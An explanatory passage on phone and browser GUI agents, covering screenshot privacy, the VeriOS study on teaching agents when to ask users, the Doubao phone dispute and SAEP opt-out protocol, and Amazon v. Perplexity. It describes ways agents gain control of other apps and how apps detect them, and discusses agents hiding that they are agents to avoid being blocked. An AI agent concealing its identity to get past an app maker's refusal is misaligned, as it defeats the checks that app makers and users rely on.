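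Long tasks produce many screenshots. At one action per step, Opus 4.7 could send roughly 300 images of the user's screen during an average OSWorld 2.0 task. Sending several actions in each step cut this to about 160, and cut Opus 4.8's count from 191 to 103. The benchmark uses invented inboxes and bank accounts, but screenshots of a real user's screen could expose private messages and financial details. Taking fewer screenshots reduces this exposure, but also gives the agent fewer chances to notice that an action has gone wrong.

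The people in those screenshots haven't agreed to anything. Those who recorded their work for AgentNet could at least review a recording before uploading it. An agent sends the screenshot before anyone can review it, because the model needs it to decide what to do. In the bank message example, the model has to read the login code to recognize that it is private. Asking the user before forwarding the message would keep the code from the colleague, but the server would already have it.

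Running the model on the device keeps the screen private, but phones and laptops can run only fairly small models. Wu and colleagues found in *OS-SPEAR* that larger models tended to be safer, so a user may have to choose between privacy and a lower risk of the agent pressing the wrong button. Simpler precautions include closing other windows and turning off notifications.

### Training an agent to ask

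Many of these failures would have been harmless if the agent had asked a question at the right moment. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *VeriOS*, trained an agent to do this. The researchers, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the phone maker OPPO, distinguish four kinds of situation in which an agent shouldn't simply continue:

- Something has gone wrong on the device, such as a lost connection or an unexpected pop-up.
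- The next action is sensitive, for example because it gives an app the user's location.
- The request lacks information that the agent needs.
- Several options fit the request, and only the user knows which one is right.

An earlier agent, OS-Kairos, estimates its confidence in each action and hands the task to the user when its confidence is too low. The user then has to work out the problem and operate the phone. VeriOS-Agent instead asks the user a specific question, gets an answer, and chooses the action itself. It can't ask again at the same step, which prevents an endless conversation but forces it to act even on an unclear answer.

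Wu and colleagues collected 622 screenshots from phones, tablets, desktops and websites, about 60% of them showing one of the four situations. People labeled each with the right action and, where needed, a question and the user's answer. The researchers turned each screenshot into two training examples. In one, the model gets the request and the screen, and has to name the situation and write the question. In the other, it also gets the question and answer, and has to choose the action. Training on the two examples one after the other worked better than shuffling all the examples, especially for the smaller of the two models.

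A round of GRPO followed. The reward is the average of two parts:

$$R = \frac{r_{\text{sce}} + r_{\text{act}}}{2}$$

The first part, $r_{\text{sce}}$, is 1 if the model identifies the situation and asks the right question, and 0 otherwise. The second, $r_{\text{act}}$, is 1 for a fully correct action and 0.5 if only the type of action is right. A model that asks correctly but then taps the wrong button would score (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

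The table shows how often the models chose the right action. The percentages are consistent with a test of 187 screenshots, split as shown in the column headings.

| Model | Several options (42) | Missing information (14) | Device problem (22) | Sensitive action (27) | Normal (82) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, untrained | 9.5% | 14.3% | 36.4% | 77.8% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, untrained | 16.7% | 21.4% | 50.0% | 77.8% | 72.0% |
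| VeriOS-Agent-32B, before GRPO | 45.2% | 71.4% | 81.8% | 92.6% | 69.5% |
| VeriOS-Agent-32B, after GRPO | 47.6% | 73.2% | 84.1% | 94.1% | 70.1% |

Training helped most when the request was incomplete or the device had a problem, and it didn't make the agent worse on normal screens. When several options fit, the agent was still wrong more than half the time. The final agent's published overall score is 73.8%, compared with 54.0% for the best untrained model, but its individual results, weighted by the number of screenshots, average only about 70.4%. The published score before GRPO, the reinforcement learning step, was 69.0%, which matches the individual results for that stage. Most of the gain therefore came from the labeled examples, and reinforcement learning may have added only one or two points.

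Some of the improvement also follows from the design of the test. The untrained models apparently received no answer from a user, so they could only guess which of several restaurants the user preferred. The scores for sensitive actions are also flawed, because a model that taps "Allow" without asking still gets the action right if the user would have agreed to share their location. This may be why the untrained models did so well there.

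Giving a model the right answer doesn't always help. When Wu and colleagues added correct questions and answers to the prompt of an untrained 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on normal screens fell from 37.8% to 30.5%. Recognizing when to ask is also hard. Existing models identified the situation correctly in 47 to 61% of cases, while the smaller VeriOS-Agent did so in 80%.

*VeriOS* tests single screens with prepared answers, so it doesn't show how often the agent would interrupt somebody during a whole task. OSWorld 2.0 includes six longer tasks in which the agent has to ask. In the visa task, the applicant's certificate proves funds of $12,000, but the program costs $18,000. The agent should stop and request a new certificate, then notice suspicious inconsistencies in the new one and ask again. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both strong models in early 2026, had partial scores of only 52.0%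 and 43.1% on these six tasks.

### How many questions are too many

An agent that asked the user before every tap would be very safe but almost useless. Even a low rate of unnecessary questions adds up over a long task. An agent that asks needlessly at 5% of ordinary steps would interrupt a 30-step task once or twice, which many people would tolerate, but it would interrupt a 318-step task about 16 times.

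If two of those 318 steps were dangerous and the agent asked about both, the user would get about 18 questions, of which only two would matter. People already accept cookie notices and software licenses without reading them. After a dozen pointless questions, a user may well approve the thirteenth without reading it, even if it is about deleting a folder. The agent can then go ahead with the user's apparent consent, although the confirmation has protected nobody.

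A sensible agent would weigh the likely harm against the cost of interrupting. If an action has a probability $p$ of being wrong, a wrong action costs $H$, and a question costs the user $c$ in time and attention, the agent should ask when

$$p \, H > c$$

Suppose a question costs the user the equivalent of 50 cents. An agent that is 80% sure which photo filter the user wants should apply it without asking, because a wrong choice costs perhaps ten cents to reverse. An agent that is 99% sure about a $500 payment should ask, because the expected loss is $5. An agent that decides when to ask using only its confidence, as OS-Kairos does, would be more likely to ask about the filter than the payment. VeriOS partly solves this by treating sensitive actions as a separate category, but its reward has no term for how much harm a missed question could do.

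The calculation assumes that the user reads the question. A specific question such as "This message contains a login code from your bank. Forward it anyway?" points out what the user may have overlooked, while "Allow this action?" gives them little information. An agent can also collect minor uncertainties and raise them together at the end, provided that it has done nothing irreversible in the meantime and reports all of them.

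## The Doubao phone and the question of who may let an agent into an app

An agent can ask its user before every risky tap and still lack permission from the company that runs the app. This became a public dispute in December 2025, when ByteDance built a GUI agent into a phone and several of China's biggest apps blocked it.

### An assistant with the phone maker's permissions

Doubao is the name of ByteDance's AI model and chatbot. The Doubao phone assistant launched on December 1, 2025, on the Nubia M153, a phone ByteDance developed with ZTE. The phone cost 3,499 yuan (about $495) and was available only to developers and people in the industry, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*. Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025) reports that it sold out immediately. ByteDance planned to license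 the assistant to other Chinese phone makers, according to Scientific American.

The user gave a spoken command, and the assistant used as many apps as the task required. *AI手机一上线，大厂集体“掀桌子”* (2025), an article in the Chongqing newspaper 重庆商报, describes a tester's videos in which the assistant opened one shopping app after another, compared prices as a person would, and ordered from the cheapest. It could also book flights, answer WeChat messages, and like or comment on videos.

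Android normally stops one app from tapping buttons in another. ZTE lifted that restriction for the assistant by granting it INJECT_EVENTS, a permission that phone makers usually keep for their own system components. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* cites technical experts who said this let the assistant read the screen as well as tap it. In standard Android, however, INJECT_EVENTS covers only touches and keystrokes, and capturing the screen requires a separate permission, which the phone maker can also grant.

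### Four ways to control another app

An agent on Android can get this kind of control in several ways, which leave different traces for an app to find.

| Method | Who allows it | What the agent can read | How an app can notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility service | The user, in the phone's settings | The text list of elements, and screenshots | It can ask Android which services are on |
| System permission | The phone maker | Whatever the phone maker permits | It can check the phone's model and look for mechanical taps |
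| Developer connection | The user, in the developer options | The text list of elements, and screenshots | It can ask Android whether USB debugging is on |
| Virtual screen | Usually the phone maker | The apps open on that screen | It can ask Android which screen it is on |

An accessibility service is a program, such as a screen reader for blind people, that can read and press the elements of other apps. An app can mark a window as secure, which blacks it out in screenshots, but an accessibility service can usually still read its text. Since Android 14, developers have been able to hide sensitive elements from services that are not declared as accessibility tools. Criminals have used malicious accessibility services to empty bank accounts, so banks have reason to distrust an unfamiliar one. But an app that refuses to run whenever any accessibility service is on also locks out blind customers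 who use screen readers.

Taps sent with a system permission are harder for an app to detect because they reach it through the same channel as real ones. The app can look for signs that no finger was involved, such as identical pressure every time, or it can refuse to run on that model of phone. The phone maker can even let an agent capture windows marked as secure, and the app can't prevent that while it is running.

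AppAgent connects through Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool that also has the INJECT_EVENTS permission, but only while the user leaves USB debugging on. Some banking apps won't open with that setting on.

With a virtual screen, the phone opens the app on a second, invisible display, and the agent works there while the user does something else. The agent still needs one of the other methods to tap. Its screenshots leave out notifications and other apps, which is better for privacy than capturing the whole phone, but the user is less likely to notice a wrong tap. Secure windows stay blank on a virtual screen unless the system has approved that screen for protected content.

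Companies can also use their own servers to look for automation. An account that opens 40 product pages in a minute looks automated regardless of how the taps reached the phone.

### What ByteDance gave up in December

Within days of the launch, WeChat sent warnings to M153 users and logged some of them out. Tencent, which owns WeChat, said it had taken no specific action and that users might have triggered its existing security controls. That could well be true, since a system built to catch fraud would probably react to simulated taps whether or not Tencent knew about the phone. Some banking apps also blocked the assistant, and restrictions spread to Alibaba's shopping app Taobao, the payment app Alipay and Tencent's game Honor of Kings. ManilaShaker also lists the shopping app Pinduoduo and the food delivery app Ele.me, and reports that some users' accounts were frozen after they tried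 to control these apps with the assistant, though they could still use the apps by hand.

By December 8, ByteDance had confirmed that it was scaling the assistant back, according to Tech Edition's *ByteDance faces growing resistance as Chinese apps block its AI-driven smartphone* (2025). The restrictions stopped the assistant from opening banking and payment apps, collecting rewards that companies offer to human users, or playing competitive games, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025).

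These restrictions are a sensible start. A payment is hard to reverse, a daily reward for opening an app is worthless to the company if a program collects it, and a ranked game is unfair if one player's phone plays for them. But the restrictions didn't cover chat apps, where the assistant can read what other people have written. ByteDance said that the phone doesn't store user activity on the company's servers and that it won't train AI on this data, but the phone could still send a screenshot to a server for the model to read.

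### A protocol for refusing

ByteDance released a consumer version of the assistant on September 14, 2026, and it went on sale two days later in the Nubia NaviX Ultra. In an example from Ma (2026), *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus*, a user asks for a car to the office, and the assistant confirms the address, picks a type of car and starts the order. ByteDance offered control of other apps only as a beta feature, and this time it gave app makers a way to refuse that control.

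The Doubao phone assistant's Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP) lets a developer forbid all automation in an app, or only screenshots, simulated input or changes to content, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site. Permissions can also differ from page to page, so a bank could let the agent read a list of branches but keep it off the page for transfers. If an app allowed screenshots but not taps, the agent could explain a confusing form but not fill it in.

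For the first 30 days, the assistant operated only the phone's built-in apps, ByteDance's own apps, and others whose makers had agreed. A reporter for the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 tried the new phone on the day it went on sale and found that the assistant couldn't post, order food or shop inside WeChat, the social app Xiaohongshu, the delivery app Meituan or Taobao (*“豆包手机二代”落地*, 2026). The rule was meant to respect other companies' wishes, but it also gave ByteDance's apps an advantage on the phone during that period.

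The 30 days ended on October 14, and ByteDance published a list of the apps that had refused. *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* (Yicai Global, 2026) gives the total as 151, *豆包手机公布拒绝操作应用清单* (罗, 2026) gives 153, and *155款APP拒绝豆包助手AI自动化操作* (杨, 2026) gives 155. By Yicai's count, 65 of the apps are tied to Tencent, 23 to Alibaba, 14 to the short-video company Kuaishou and 11 to Meituan, which together make up three quarters of the total. The others include two large banks, the three biggest telecom operators, and the AI apps DeepSeek and Kimi.

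The list doesn't include the companies' reasons. 杨 cites both security and control over user traffic. Preventing fraud is a plausible reason for a bank, but less so for a chatbot like Kimi, whose maker may not want a competitor's assistant between it and its users.

Apps whose makers haven't answered are now treated as open, and ByteDance is gradually giving the assistant access to them based on its own assessment of each app's risk. Developers can still refuse later, and ByteDance promises to respond within three working days. This is weak consent, because a small developer may never have heard of SAEP. ByteDance wrote the protocol and maintains the list, so neither is a government rule, and other companies' agents don't have to follow them.

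SAEP does not settle every conflict either. On September 24, Honor of Kings warned NaviX Ultra users about their device and logged them out. Doubao's team said the assistant had not operated the game. The cause remains unconfirmed, but the warnings would fit a check that detects the phone itself rather than the agent's actions. If so, players would lose access just for owning a phone that could automate the game.

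### Whose permission should count

One argument for letting users decide is that people already delegate tasks on their phones. A driver can hand their phone to a passenger and ask them to order dinner, and neither needs the restaurant app company's permission. An agent doing the same job presses the same buttons in the same account. For a person who can't easily use a touchscreen, an agent may be the only practical way to use the app. If companies could veto agents, they could also block comparisons with their competitors, such as the price comparison in the Chongqing article.

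A user's permission covers only what the user is entitled to hand over. Playing a ranked game on someone else's account breaks the rules whether a person or an agent does it. Users also don't own everything on their screens. A friend who sends a WeChat message has agreed to let the recipient read it, but not an AI company.

App makers also have to deal with automation at a scale no human user could match. A bank that receives a series of simulated taps can't easily tell whether they come from a customer's assistant or from a criminal who has taken over the phone. If it accepts taps from assistants, it may also let in criminals. When the assistant itself makes a mistake, it's unclear who should pay. Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, raises this problem in SMU's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall*, along with the threat to revenue. Many apps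 are free because they show people advertisements, which an agent skips by going straight to the order page.

The fraud argument seems strong for payments, transfers and passwords, but it doesn't justify keeping an agent from searching for shoes. SAEP would let Taobao allow the search and forbid the purchase. A company that blocks agents from everything is probably protecting its customers but also its business, which is a legitimate interest but not necessarily one its customers share.

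Phone makers also have a claim to decide which programs get the INJECT_EVENTS permission, since criminals could abuse it if every app had it. The phone maker can check the agent, show the user when it is working, and withdraw the permission if something goes wrong. An app maker can't do any of this for the whole device. But the phone maker is also choosing a business partner, which weakens its claim. ZTE gave the permission to Doubao, and a user who trusts another company's agent more can't give it the permission instead. Varakantham was surprised that ZTE had granted such access without the consent of app developers.

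### Amazon v. Perplexity

American courts have faced a similar question about websites. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed in the Amazon store. Perplexity then declined to have the assistant identify itself in the line of text that browsers send to websites. Identifying itself would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out while the case continued.

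On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals threw out that order. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the user accesses Amazon.

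Amazon had argued that the assistant does much more than an ordinary browser, and noted that Perplexity itself had compared it to an efficient human shopper. Perplexity preferred to compare it to Safari filling in an address at checkout. The judges held only that receiving screenshots and sending instructions is not, in itself, entering Amazon's servers, and did not choose between the two comparisons, according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn people who use an AI browser into criminals. An injunction, they wrote, "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology," quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

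This supports the argument from delegation. Civil-liberties groups including the ACLU had urged the court to reject Amazon's interpretation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. But the ruling is much narrower than a right to use an agent anywhere. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and that Amazon could still enforce its terms of service. In an earlier case, the data company hiQ won an important ruling against LinkedIn under the same hacking law, but it later lost on breach of contract and faced $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

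MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court left its decision in place on September 10. Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. Amazon had also just begun to block Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it.

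Amazon's complaints about Muse resemble those of the Chinese app makers. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and bypasses the personalized parts of Amazon's shopping pages. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment details. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair about openness, but a delivery app is a separate business with many customers, while Comet's assistant works in the account of one customer who already has Amazon's permission to shop.

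Muse may also be in a weaker legal position than Comet. It runs on its own virtual machine (Grush, 2026, *5 AI agents you can actually use on Android in 2026*), so the shopping doesn't happen on the user's device. Ropes & Gray warn that the result could be different if an agent contacts a website's servers directly. The Doubao assistant is closer to Comet because it operates apps on the user's own phone, although an American ruling has no force in China.

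Even where the law favors the user, it doesn't require a company to make its site work with an agent, so Amazon could block Muse without winning a lawsuit.

### Google's two routes

Google makes both Android and the Gemini models, so it doesn't need a deal like the one between ByteDance and ZTE. *スマホの操作はAIに任せる時代へ* (石野, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Gemini could operate Android apps automatically. It does so only in a list of selected apps, whereas SAEP now lets an agent operate any app whose maker hasn't refused. Google's approach is less likely to surprise an app maker, but Gemini can operate fewer apps for the user, and Google has a great deal of influence over which ones.

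Google also lets its competitors' agents operate a real Android phone. Its ARTEMIS project works with Claude, OpenAI's Codex or OpenClaw, an open-source agent, according to Legouge (2026), in *Ce projet de Google transforme votre smartphone Android en terrain de jeu*. The agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving models access to outside tools. The person setting up the phone chooses the agent, which neither the Doubao phone nor Gemini's automation allows. But ARTEMIS can't make an app accept that agent, and a bank that detects automated taps can still end the session. Access to the whole phone also increases the risk, since the agent can reach every account on it, even when planted text has misled it.

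### Dependence on app makers again

Siri had to wait for developers to write code for it, and screen control was supposed to free agents from that wait. SAEP requires only that an app's developer not refuse, so the assistant can still learn to use a recipe app whose developer has never thought about agents.

Working through the screen no longer gives the Doubao assistant an advantage in WeChat, Taobao and Alipay, because their makers have as much control over it as they would if it needed an API. As Hsiao (2026) writes in *ByteDance's second AI-agent phone drops forced automation for permission*, models can now operate a phone, but what matters is whether app makers will allow it, and so far the answer is "mostly not yet."

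The apps that refuse the agent, about 150 in all, include the ones people use most, and buyers of the new phone have complained about this. The refusals matter most for tasks that involve several apps. If an agent is allowed to use four out of five of the apps a person needs, and a task takes three of them chosen at random, it can finish only about half of such tasks ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). A price comparison that leaves out Taobao may not be useful, even if it covers many smaller shops.

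App companies can also agree to let agents in. Grush notes that Anthropic's assistant Claude Duet works well with Walmart, which has built a gateway for AI agents, and poorly with Amazon, which has not. Varakantham suggests that apps could charge agents for access or share revenue with them. That might persuade companies that depend on advertising, but agents would again rely on APIs, this time paid ones, which would favor agent makers that can afford the fees.

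An agent could avoid all of this by hiding that it is an agent, as Comet's assistant did when Perplexity declined to label it. Companies would then have to guess which users are agents from the phone's model or the rhythm of the taps, and would sometimes be wrong. People who tap in unusual ways or rely on a screen reader would be among the first to be locked out. Agents that identify themselves would avoid this problem, but every app maker could then easily refuse them. Agent makers therefore have little reason to identify their agents unless app makers face some limit on refusing or lose something by it.
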